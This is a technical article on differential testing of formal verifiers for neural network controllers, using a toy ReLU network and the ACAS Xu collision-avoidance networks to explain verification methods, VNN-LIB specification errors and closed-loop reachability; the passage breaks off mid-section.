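# Differential testing of formal verifiers for neural network controllers

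## Neural network controllers, verifiers and differential testing

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that maps measured states of a physical system to control commands or advisories. A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove that the network, or the system it controls, always satisfies a stated property, or to find an input that violates it. Differential testing of verifiers means giving the same network and property to several independently written verifiers and investigating every case where one reports a proof and another reports a violation.

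Learned controllers now appear in autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power-system regulation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, gives the usual reason for formally verifying them, which is that no number of test runs can provide the guarantees that safety-critical use requires. Falsification, the automated search for an input that violates a specification, has the same limit. It is good at finding bugs, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, but failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists.

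*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function to the result. Most verification work concerns the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is active when z is positive and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Within any region of inputs where no neuron switches between active and inactive, the network is a linear function plus a constant, but verification is hard because there can be so many of these regions.

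A very small network is enough to show how verifiers work:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

The network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. For inputs between 0 and 1, the second neuron is inactive and f(x) = x. For inputs between 1 and 2, both neurons are active and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The output therefore rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, like a throttle command that saturates, so its true range is [0, 1].

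### ACAS Xu

The standard example of a realistic controller is ACAS Xu, the variant of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. It issues horizontal turn advisories to an aircraft (the ownship) when another aircraft (the intruder) is nearby. Its designers computed the advisories offline by dynamic programming and stored them in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concern about the memory of certified avionics hardware. Researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in under 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes these networks as an early prototype, and verification researchers have studied this prototype ever since.

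The prototype consists of 45 networks. The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which network runs. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each, 300 in all, and five outputs, one score for each advisory. The advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score. This matters when writing a specification, because most classifiers pick the class with the highest score.

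Before the networks existed, certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient for the networks, because faulty behaviour can occur between any two simulated points.

### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop property concerns a single execution of the network. It requires the outputs to satisfy some condition for all inputs in some region. For example, one ACAS Xu property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved this property for all 42 networks they tried.

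That result does not show that the aircraft avoid each other, because an aircraft takes time to turn, and the controller runs again every second and may change its advice. A closed-loop property covers the behavior over time of the network and the physical system it controls, usually called the plant. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), a closed-loop verification problem must specify a set of initial states, the controller, the plant's dynamics, a time step, a number of steps, and the unsafe states at each step. The task is to determine whether any trajectory from an initial state enters an unsafe state.

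The toy network can satisfy an open-loop property and still make the plant unsafe. Suppose the plant moves according to x(t+1) = x(t) + f(x(t))/2, and leaving [0, 2] is dangerous. The open-loop property "the command never exceeds 1" is true, but from x = 1 the state goes to 1.5, then 2, then 2.5, which is outside [0, 2].

Much the same happened with ACAS Xu. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop under assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from the collision states, first on a version of the system that rounds its state to a grid, and refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original networks also fail. In these encounters, the aircraft start outside the system's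 operating range of 60,760 feet and end less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude.

Different tools check the two kinds of property. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, points out that open-loop tools cannot establish safety over time, whereas closed-loop tools propagate sets of reachable states through the network and plant together, with errors that compound from step to step.

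### Queries and verdicts

A query is one network with one specification, written as the conditions that a counterexample would have to meet. The annual competition for these tools follows the same convention, according to its latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). For the toy network, the property "the command stays below 1.5" turns into the query

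0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and f(x) ≥ 1.5.

*Unsat* (unsatisfiable) is the safe verdict, a claim that no input meets these conditions and the property therefore holds. *Sat* (satisfiable) is the unsafe verdict, a claim that a counterexample exists. With 0.8 in place of 1.5, the right answer would be sat, and x = 0.9 is a counterexample that anyone can replay. *Unknown* means that the tool reached neither verdict, often because it ran out of time. An unknown from one tool doesn't contradict an unsat from another, so the pair is not a disagreement.

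Katz and colleagues obtained all of these outcomes on ACAS Xu. One property requires that the score for clear of conflict stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier returned unsat for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. For another property, on what a network may advise after a weak left turn when vertical separation is large, it returned sat, and the counterexample confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that simulations had also found. For a third, it returned sat for 35 networks, but on reflection the behaviour was acceptable. So a sat verdict refutes the property as written, which may not be the property that matters.

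A verifier is sound if it never returns a safe verdict for a property that is false under the stated semantics, meaning the exact mathematical question the tool answers. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time and memory. A program that always prints "unknown" is sound but useless. One that always prints "sat" is both sound and complete under these definitions, so a sat verdict needs a counterexample to back it. Katz and colleagues use a stricter definition of soundness, which requires both sat and unsat verdicts to be correct.

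### How verifiers reach a verdict

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the network with a range. On [0, 2] the first neuron of f lies in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 1]. Subtracting the ranges gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. Since 2 is above 1.5, the result of the query is unknown. The output 2 is impossible, because it would need x = 2 in the first neuron and x ≤ 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic includes it because it doesn't track that both neurons take the same x as input, which is called the dependency problem. To reduce this error, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, designed their tool ReluVal to pass formulas in x through the network instead of numbers. This cut the overestimation by about 86 per cent in their evaluation. ReluVal can keep a formula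 only where a ReLU's input doesn't change sign. Since x − 1 changes sign on [0, 2], ReluVal uses the range [0, 1] for the second neuron, and the bound for f is again [−1, 2].

Linear bound propagation handles that neuron better, by enclosing it between two straight lines. Let z = x − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. Then ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. Subtracting the lower line from x gives f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 1). With α = 0 the bound is x, which reaches 2, so the query is still unknown. With α = 1 the bound is 1, and the verdict is unsat without further work. The verdict depends on the slope, and α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on this method, optimises its bounds by gradient ascent. Two correct tools of the same family can easily return unsat and unknown for the same query.

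Set propagation carries a geometric shape through the layers. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. For the toy network, write x = 1 + e with e in [−1, 1]. The first neuron is 1 + e. The second, ReLU(e), lies between e/2 and e/2 + 1/2, a strip that a zonotope represents as e/2 + 1/4 + d/4 with a new coefficient d. Subtracting the second neuron from the first gives 3/4 + e/2 − d/4, which has the range [0, 1.5]. This is much tighter than [−1, 2], but it includes 1.5, so the answer for "at least 1.5" is unknown, while the answer for "at least 1.6" would be unsat.

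A star set allows linear constraints among the coefficients. It is the set of points c + Vα with Cα ≤ d, where α is now a vector of coefficients. This form is convenient because, as Bak and Tran note, linear maps and cuts by a plane are exact, and a linear program finds the largest value in any direction. A verifier can therefore cut the set where a neuron changes state and treat each part exactly. For f, the cut is at x = 1, the parts have outputs [0, 1] and {1}, and the verdict is unsat. However, each such cut can double the number of sets. The method families also overlap. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the symbolic bounds in ReluVal are star sets.

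Branch and bound adds a search to any of these bounding methods. When the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part separately. Splitting f at x = 1 makes both ReLUs linear on each side. A symbolic calculation gives f(x) = x on the left and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1 on the right. Neither reaches 1.5, so the query is unsat. Plain interval arithmetic benefits less from the same split because it still gives [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2] on the right. A piece of width w inside [1, 2] has the interval upper bound 1 + w, so the proof needs pieces narrower than one half. Wang and colleagues proved that repeated halving reaches any desired precision in finitely many steps. The number of steps can still be very large when there are several inputs, so ReluVal first halves the input with the most influence on the output.

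The remaining approach encodes the query as constraints for a solver. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines logical case analysis with a procedure for, here, linear arithmetic. It can split on whether the second neuron of f is active. If it is, the output is 1; if not, then x ≤ 1 and the output is at most 1. Both cases contradict f(x) ≥ 1.5. With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, and Katz and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. Their tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs. It lets neurons' inputs and outputs temporarily violate the ReLU relation, repairs them one at a time, and splits into cases only after a neuron has needed five repairs. Mixed-integer programming is similar, but uses a variable restricted to 0 or 1 to record whether each undecided neuron is active. *Learning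 Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the usual compromise, which is to use convex relaxations that are sound but incomplete because the exact encoding takes too much computation.

Which method performs best depends on the query. ReluVal proved an ACAS Xu property within four hours, whereas Reluplex had timed out on it after more than five days.

### Why verifiers need testing

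The theorems that accompany the methods above cover the algorithms but not the code that implements them. Katz and colleagues are unusually frank about this gap in Reluplex. They proved its calculus sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but the program uses floating point because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower and a large network can require millions of simplex steps. The program measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its table of equations when the error exceeds one millionth. They write that this safeguard raises confidence but "does not guarantee soundness". Coding mistakes, such as a wrong index or a flipped inequality, can also make a program depart from its theorem.

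Experience with other formal tools suggests that such mistakes are common. Donaldson (2026) reports that Csmith, which generates random C programs for testing compilers, exposed fifty bugs in Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code. His own group found both soundness and completeness bugs in commercial checkers that hardware companies trust to sign off designs. However, he is not fully convinced that such bugs are very dangerous in practice. His doubt is fair, since a bug does harm only if somebody relies on a verdict it produces. For a controller, the main concern is a false unsat verdict, because it comes with no counterexample to inspect.

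This is an instance of the oracle problem, where an oracle is a means of determining the correct result of a test. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the problem as distinguishing correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. A sat verdict is easy to check by running the network on the counterexample, but there is generally no way to check an unsat verdict without solving the query again. Even the organisers of the verification competition do not normally know the right answers to their benchmarks in advance.

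Differential testing began as a way around this difficulty for compilers. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use at the computer maker DIGITAL, where a generator produced random C programs and fed each one to several compilers. The testers did not need to know what a program should print. If one compiler gave a different result from the rest, crashed or looped forever, they had a candidate bug. The method uses machine time to save human effort, since most tests show nothing and people look only at the few that differ. It found new bugs every day. One compiler rejected the valid expression 1 == 1 == 1, and another evaluated a nonzero constant as false. Most of the bugs were in the comparison compilers, although a significant number were in DIGITAL's own.

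McKeeman wrote *candidate* because the C standard leaves some constructs open, so a program can print different results under two compilers that are both correct. His team reran every differing program with checks built into its arithmetic and discarded the test if the program had strayed outside the standard. Verifiers have the same problem. If two tools return sat and unsat because they interpret the specification differently or model time differently, the disagreement is only apparent, and each may be correct for the problem it solved. The disagreement is genuine when both tools were solving the same problem, and then at least one of them is wrong.

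## Giving every tool the same specification

A disagreement between two verifiers is informative only if both worked on the same query, so a differential test starts with files that every tool can read. The standard format for networks is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which stores a network's weights and its graph of operators, such as matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU. The standard format for specifications is VNN-LIB, which borrows its syntax from SMT-LIB, the input language of SMT solvers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony et al., 2026) points out that an SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem, whereas a VNN-LIB file only constrains the inputs and outputs of a network stored in a separate file. This separation lets a verifier work on the same model file that runs in deployment, but it also means that two tools can differ in how they read either file.

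### An ACAS Xu property in VNN-LIB

Property 3 of ACAS Xu is the one that forbids clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. CAISAR's *acas xu*, a manual page for a platform that runs several verifiers, gives the input limits in physical units. The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the angle to the intruder is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, and the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, so the intruder points almost straight back at the ownship. The ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. In VNN-LIB 1.0, the query looks like this:

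```
; distance to the intruder
(assert (>= X_0 -0.303531156))
(assert (<= X_0 -0.298552812))
; angle to the intruder
(assert (>= X_1 -0.009549297))
(assert (<= X_1 0.009549297))
; relative heading of the intruder
(assert (>= X_2 0.493380324))
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))
; speed of the ownship
(assert (>= X_3 0.3))
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))
; speed of the intruder
(assert (>= X_4 0.3))
(assert (<= X_4 0.5))
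; clear of conflict has the lowest score
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

A semicolon starts a comment. The comparison sign comes before the two things it compares, so `(>= X_3 0.3)` means X_3 ≥ 0.3. X_0 to X_4 are the network's five inputs, and Y_0 to Y_4 are its five scores, with Y_0 the score for clear of conflict. All the conditions must hold at once.

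The limits look unfamiliar because the networks take normalised inputs. Normalising the distance means subtracting 19,791.091 from its value in feet and dividing by 60,261, so 1,500 feet becomes −0.3035. Angles are divided by 2π. The ownship's speed becomes (v − 650)/1,100 and the intruder's (v − 600)/1,200, so both lower speed limits become 0.3. The three upper limits of 0.5 are the top of the networks' input range, a heading of π and speeds of 1,200 feet per second. The manual's statement of the property doesn't include them, so whoever writes the file has to supply them.

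The last four lines say that clear of conflict has the lowest score, which is exactly what the property forbids, because a query describes a counterexample. The property has the form "for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where P describes the situation and Q the desired behaviour. It fails exactly when some x satisfies P(x) and not Q(f(x)), so that is what goes into the file. VNN-LIB can only ask whether such an x exists, so the author has to negate the property by hand, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, complain. For property 3, Q is

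Y_1 < Y_0 or Y_2 < Y_0 or Y_3 < Y_0 or Y_4 < Y_0.

Negation turns each "or" into "and" and each Y_i < Y_0 into Y_0 ≤ Y_i, which gives the four lines. If an author forgot to negate Q, sat would show only that the network behaves well for at least one input, and unsat would mean that it behaves badly for every input.

### Translation errors

Every tool converts the file into its own data structures. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, has a function that turns an ACAS Xu file into vectors of lower and upper bounds and a list of half-spaces (sets of points on one side of a plane), according to VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*. Other tools have their own input languages, and the tester must rewrite the query for them. Mistakes in either step make the tools appear to disagree, and a few are particularly easy to make.

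A network accepts any numbers, so nothing crashes if a translator passes on physical units instead of normalised values. If the distance X_0 is left at 1,500 to 1,800 feet, the verifier examines an intruder more than 90 million feet away, and its verdict may be correct for that distance. Both normalised and physical units are in use. *Add ACAS XU property #1 in why3 syntax* (Alberti, 2021) states property 1, which concerns a distant and slow intruder, with a distance between 0.6 and 0.6798577687. The upper limit is the normalised value of 60,760 feet, the end of the system's operating range. A later version in the CAISAR source code converts inputs and outputs back to physical units before it compares the score with the limit of 1,500. If a translator compared the normalised score with 1,500, the limit would be far too loose, and an unsat result would not establish the property. Documentation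 can also mix the two conventions. A draft of the CAISAR manual in the Frama-C repository notes that its numbers differ from the specification because they come from the files of another verifier, Marabou.

ACAS Xu picks the advisory with the lowest score, but MathWorks distributes a MATLAB example in which the networks' outputs are multiplied by −1, so the highest score wins. The MathWorks instructions for running α,β-CROWN on these networks therefore change one option from "max" to "min". Using either setting with the other version of the networks would make the verifier check the wrong end of the ranking. For property 3, it would check whether the network can rank clear of conflict as the worst advisory, which a good network should do when an intruder is straight ahead.

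Confusing "and" with "or" when translating a property can change the verdict. Suppose the five scores for some input are 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Weak left has the lowest score, so this input is not a counterexample to property 3. If a translator joined the last four lines with "or", the input would become a counterexample because 0.3 ≤ 0.4, and a sat verdict would be much easier to reach. Robustness properties require the network's decision to stay the same under small changes to the input. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that a counterexample to such a property is an input for which any of the other classes wins, so the competition requires authors to encode it as a disjunction. A tool that read this "or" as "and" would look for an input on which all the other classes beat the correct one,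 and would tend to return unsat for networks that are not robust.

**Strict or non-strict inequality.** The largest output of the toy network f on [0, 2] is exactly 1. Therefore

0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and f(x) ≥ 1 is sat, with x = 1 as a counterexample, while

0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and f(x) > 1 is unsat.

Query files with strict and non-strict inequalities differ by one character. Testers constantly need the strict form, because a query negates the property and negating a non-strict condition gives a strict one. If f is the command, the property "the command never exceeds 1" is f ≤ 1, so its query is f > 1. Ladner and colleagues report that the parser of Agate, a new entrant in 2026, did not support strict inequalities when its developer submitted the tool. If the tester writes f ≥ 1 instead, the query also counts inputs where f = 1 as counterexamples, although they satisfy the property. An unsat verdict then still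 proves the original property, but a sat verdict may not refute it.

Ties between scores raise the same problem. In the file above, an input for which clear of conflict and weak left share the lowest score is a counterexample, but it would not be if the file used < instead of ≤. What the aircraft does in a tie depends on code outside the network. Numerical tolerance, a small violation that a tool ignores, makes these boundaries even less exact.

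**Discrete inputs.** Some controller inputs take only a few values, such as a switch. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of Yes and No encoded as 0.0 and 1.0. The exact constraint is "x = 0 or x = 1", but each "or" adds computation, so people usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The verifier may then return x = 0.97, which is neither Yes nor No. If x in the toy network were a selector with settings 0, 1 and 2, the output would always be 0 or 1, so "f(x) is between 0.4 and 0.6" would be unsat. Over the whole interval [0, 2], it is sat, with x = 0.5.

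### Differences in reading the network

Even a perfect translation of the specification doesn't help if the tools interpret the network differently. ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues quote its one-sentence description of convolution, the basic operation of image networks, which describes the inputs and states only that the operator produces an output. The documentation refers readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch for details of some operators, including how addition combines arrays of different shapes. Each verifier's developers then write their own version of the operator. There is little room for these versions to differ on the ACAS Xu networks, which consist of matrix products, additions and ReLUs, but much more on a controller that takes camera images.

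Some tools also don't support every operator a network uses. Agate could not handle operations whose output shape depends on the input, and Bright, another tool in the 2026 competition, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. An error message is harmless here because it counts as unknown. It is risky, however, to rewrite the network for one tool and give the others the original. If a rewrite is unavoidable, every tool should get the rewritten file, as happened with the competition's two-level lattice networks. These have several parallel computation paths, but many tools accept only a plain stack of layers, so the networks' proposer stacked the paths and submitted that version for every tool.

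Sometimes the specification is built into the network. In one competition benchmark, for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, the permitted output depends on the input. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express this, so the proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a layer that computes the limits. Another benchmark combines the plant's dynamics, the controller and the safety constraints in a single network. This workaround is reasonable, and all tools receive the same file. However, if the added layers contain a mistake, every tool checks the same faulty problem, and comparing their verdicts will not reveal the mistake.

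### What version 1.0 left open and what version 2.0 changed

Many of the errors above are hard to blame on anyone because VNN-LIB 1.0 had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser. Every team wrote its own parser, and Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what the tools accepted. Roy and colleagues go further, saying that solvers had implemented "mutually incompatible variants". The standard also had no types, so an author could not state whether a tool should treat the network's numbers as real numbers or as the computer's floating-point numbers. It had no formal semantics either, so no rule turned a file into a precise mathematical problem. Developers of other software adapted to the tools instead of the standard. For example, the change log in OCaml's *package caisar* lists a printer for VNN-LIB "as supported by" nnenum and α,β-CROWN.

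A query could mention only one network, with one input array and one output array. To compare two networks, or two runs of the same network, people first merged the models into one file, so the file they verified was not the file they deployed. Queries were also long. Cordeiro and colleagues note that for an image network, a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics needs a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

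Version 2.0 came out in December 2025. It has a formal grammar. A file begins with a version number, then declares the networks with their inputs and outputs, and then lists the assertions. The following declarations and assertions ask whether the toy network ever lowers its output when its input rises:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
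  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (<= U[0] 2.0))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The line `(equal-to f)` makes g a second copy of the same model file. X and U are the two inputs, with X no larger than U, and the last line requires the smaller input to have the larger output. Since f never decreases, the answer is unsat. Because g is declared identical to f, the tool can also reuse bounds from one copy for the other.

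The type `real` lets a tool treat the network as a function on real numbers, and anyone who writes `real` accepts that the verdict may be wrong for the program that runs. A query can instead use the network's own type, such as `float32`, and is then about the floating-point computation. Types also catch some mistakes before verification starts, such as an index outside the declared shape or a comparison between an integer and a floating-point number.

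Under the semantics, a query is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes all its assertions true. Roy and colleagues checked the consistency of the whole definition in Agda, a proof assistant. When a tool misread a version 1.0 file and so appeared to disagree with other tools, its developers could reply that the syntax was never fixed. A version 2.0 file has one correct reading, so a tool that reads it differently has a bug, even if its verification algorithm is correct.

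The standard does not define the network. Roy and colleagues wrote it against an abstract interface, which they call a network theory, that requires a model format to provide number types, models and the function that each model computes. This lets one version of VNN-LIB serve many versions of ONNX, but ONNX has yet to define the function formally. A working group started in 2024 on a well-defined subset of ONNX for safety-related systems, and as of 2026 it had announced no release date. People sometimes omit the ONNX or VNN-LIB version from a verification task, and Roy and colleagues advise recording both. The types also cannot detect wrong units, because 1,500 feet and −0.3035 are both just numbers.

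Shared software may help as much as the formal definition. In *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, Daggitt (2025) announced type-checking parsers for C++ and Python, with a Julia package to follow. He said the parsers ran 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers. He also announced a standard command-line interface for tools to report which features they support, so that they can reject unsupported queries instead of guessing.

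The 2026 competition adopted version 2.0 quickly. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track came with a version 2.0 specification alongside the old one. In the extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to include, four of the six came only in version 2.0, including two ACAS Xu sets, one on monotonicity and one on isomorphic networks. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, added support for several networks and inputs. But the transition is incomplete. SobolBox still reads only version 1.0, Agate uses its own parser for 2.0, and tools fell back to the 1.0 file when they met a construct they did not support. Two tools can therefore report on the same benchmark instance after reading different files, so anyone who uses the results for differential testing should record which file each tool read. The organisers aim to move entirely to version 2.0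 next year.

### Verification as a programming language problem

Cordeiro and colleagues think that a better file format is only part of the remedy. They argue that the field has concentrated on fast algorithms and neglected the languages in which people state what a network should do. The engineer has in mind a property about aircraft, feet and advisories, and usually a script that nobody has verified translates it into the inequalities on normalised numbers that the verifier receives.

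A proof about a whole program can be divided into three parts. First, the verifier proves a property of the network alone, such as the one in the VNN-LIB file above. Second, someone has to show that this property implies the intended one in physical units, given the code that normalises the measurements and interprets the scores. Third, they have to show that the larger program is correct if the physical property holds. Existing verifiers do only the first part. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the difference between the physical property and the numerical one. They also describe a gap between the ONNX file and the software that actually runs, since trained networks are often converted to ONNX by hand, without any guarantee.

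They would prefer a single language for the network, its training and its specification, with types rich enough to express properties such as robustness. A compiler would then generate the queries from programs in that language. They say the language should support five things: rigorous semantics, ways to handle each of the two gaps, proof certificates, and training towards a property. By their count, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, supports none of the five.

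That comparison is a little unfair, since α,β-CROWN is a solver and does that job very well. The paper also recommends languages that some of its authors develop. Still, its diagnosis applies well to differential testing. Using the wrong units, forgetting a negation and writing "and" for "or" are all mistakes made when translating by hand, and a compiler could prevent them without a new verification algorithm. The all-embracing language is much further off, but a tester can get most of the benefit from a front end that generates queries for existing tools.

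### Front ends for several verifiers

DNNV, CAISAR and Vehicle are front ends of this kind. The user writes the property once, in a language closer to ordinary mathematics, and the front end produces the input for a verifier.

DNNV, a framework by Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, has its own specification language, DNNP. Cordeiro and colleagues mention it only briefly and object that it lacks quantifiers (phrases such as "for all x") and strong typing.

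CAISAR uses WhyML, the language of an established program verification platform, with added types for vectors and networks. A user can define once what it means for the network to advise a given action, and reuse the definition in several ACAS Xu properties. CAISAR can generate VNN-LIB, so it works with a wide range of verifiers, and it can also translate the network itself into SMT-LIB for general-purpose solvers. That makes it the most natural choice of the three for differential testing. However, CAISAR sometimes changes the network. Its source code, hosted by Frama-C, turns parts of the specification into extra network operations, for example a minus sign into a multiplication by −1. It stops with an error on terms it can't convert, such as conditionals.

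Vehicle is stricter than CAISAR. Its types include array sizes, so it can reject a specification with four inputs for a five-input network before any verifier runs. Users can describe the normalisation in the specification, and in 2025 Cordeiro and colleagues knew of no other language that addressed the embedding gap. Vehicle can also generate a training objective from the same property, and export a verified property to Agda for a proof about the surrounding system. However, it connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR and cannot make several of them work together.

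With any of these front ends, all the verifiers receive queries from the same translator, so most of the apparent disagreements described above disappear. However, this also hides mistakes in the translator. If it normalises the distance wrongly, every verifier solves the same wrong problem, and they may all agree. Without a front end, the two hand-written versions would probably have contradicted each other, and somebody would have investigated. The new shared parsers for VNN-LIB carry the same risk on a smaller scale. A sensible compromise is to generate the queries with a front end, but also write a few by hand directly from the original property and compare the verdicts.

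### Trial queries

A few queries with obvious answers are worth running on each tool before a real comparison. The toy network with a constant second output is enough for most of them. Its outputs are Y_0 = f(x) and Y_1 = 2, and x ranges over [0, 2] unless a query specifies another range.

| Conditions | Right verdict | Likely cause of the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Y_0 ≥ 1.5 | unsat | sat and unsat swapped |
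| Y_0 ≥ 0.8 | sat | sat and unsat swapped |
| Y_0 ≥ 1 | sat | ≥ read as > |
| Y_0 > 1 | unsat | > read as ≥ |
| Y_0 ≤ 0.2 and Y_0 ≥ 0.8 | unsat | "and" read as "or" |
| Y_0 ≤ 0.2 or Y_0 ≥ 0.8 | sat | "or" read as "and" |
| Y_0 ≤ Y_1 | sat | outputs in the wrong order, or signs reversed |
| Y_1 ≤ Y_0 | unsat | outputs in the wrong order, or signs reversed |
| x = 0.5 and Y_0 ≤ 0.4 | unsat | the tool rescales the input |
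| x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 1 | unsat | no check for an empty input region |

An incomplete tool may return unknown for some of these queries, especially Y_0 > 1, where its bound has to be exact. That result is acceptable, but it doesn't test whether the tool handles the strict inequality correctly. For each sat verdict, the tester should run the network on the counterexample.

Another trial uses the real controller. The tester takes a state in physical units, normalises it with the controller's own code, runs the network on it with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files, and records the outputs. A query then fixes all the inputs at that state, in physical units, and checks whether any output differs from its recorded value by more than a small margin. This query goes through the same translation as the real ones. The answer should be unsat. Any other answer from a tool that should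 be able to decide the query suggests wrong units, inputs in the wrong order, or an operator that the tool implements differently. The query covers a single point, so even a slow verifier should finish quickly.

The competition already runs every tool on tiny networks, but only to measure how long each takes to start. Checking the answers too takes little work and can save a lot of trouble. A last-minute bug in how Agate handled counterexamples made them invalid, and the organisers counted 955 of its results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. Running the second query in the table and replaying its counterexample might well have exposed the bug before submission.

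## Comparing tools on the closed loop

A query about a network alone can be written in two files. A closed-loop problem also needs a plant, a control period and a rule for when the safety condition must hold, and no standard format covers these. The main annual comparison of closed-loop tools is a category of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verifiers of physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) says that the organisers share the plant models as MATLAB functions and the specifications as plain text. The people who set up each tool therefore make many of the semantic choices themselves, so two tools can easily solve different problems.

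### How closed-loop verifiers work

A plant with a single state x is enough to show the method. Its motion is dx/dt = u, and the controller is the network

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) = −x,

which always pushes x towards 0. Suppose that the controller reads the state every 0.5 seconds and holds its command in between, and that x starts anywhere in [0.9, 1.1].

A closed-loop verifier alternates between bounding the network's output over the current set of states and bounding the plant's motion until the next reading. With interval arithmetic, u lies in [−1.1, −0.9] during the first period. The state changes by half of u, so at t = 0.5 it lies in [0.9 − 0.55, 1.1 − 0.45] = [0.35, 0.65]. This interval is an enclosure, a computed set claimed to contain every state the system can reach at a given time. The verifier uses it as the set of states for the next period. Two more rounds give [0.025, 0.475]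 and [−0.2125, 0.4625].

The true sets are much smaller. Each period takes x to x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so at t = 1.5 the state lies in [0.1125, 0.1375]. The true set's width halves every period, while the enclosure's width grows by 50% because of the dependency problem, this time between x and u. After three periods the enclosure includes negative numbers, so the tool cannot prove that x never falls below 0, although this is true.

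Practical tools reduce this error by carrying formulas from one step to the next. A Taylor model, for example, is a polynomial in the initial state and time, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops. It encloses the network's output between linear functions of the state and combines these with Taylor models of the plant from the Flow* library. On the toy system, it could use u = −x directly and obtain x(0.5) = 0.5x(0) exactly. JuliaReach combines Taylor models for the plant with zonotopes for the network. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which, unlike ordinary zonotopes, allow the coefficients to be multiplied together. NNV propagates star sets through the network and uses CORA for nonlinear plants. immrax, from Georgia Tech, constructs a larger system in which a single trajectory bounds all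 trajectories of the original.

If the enclosures avoid the unsafe states at every moment, the property holds. But if an enclosure overlaps the unsafe states, the overlap may contain only states that the system never reaches, so set propagation usually ends in "verified" or "unknown". It can prove a violation only when an entire enclosure consists of unsafe states, which rarely happens when the initial set is large.

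This happens easily with a tiny initial set, so tools search for violations separately. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one violates the specification, it repeats that run with reachability analysis, because simulations are not sound. JuliaReach computes enclosures from a single initial point, NNV has done the same from a smaller initial region, and CROWN-Reach has a falsifier that samples initial states. Whether a tool returns "violated" therefore depends on how well it searches, and "unknown" often means that both the proof and the search failed.

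### Which choices have to match

Under continuous feedback, the controller updates its command at every instant. Real digital controllers use sample-and-hold, reading the state once per control period and keeping the command constant until the next reading.

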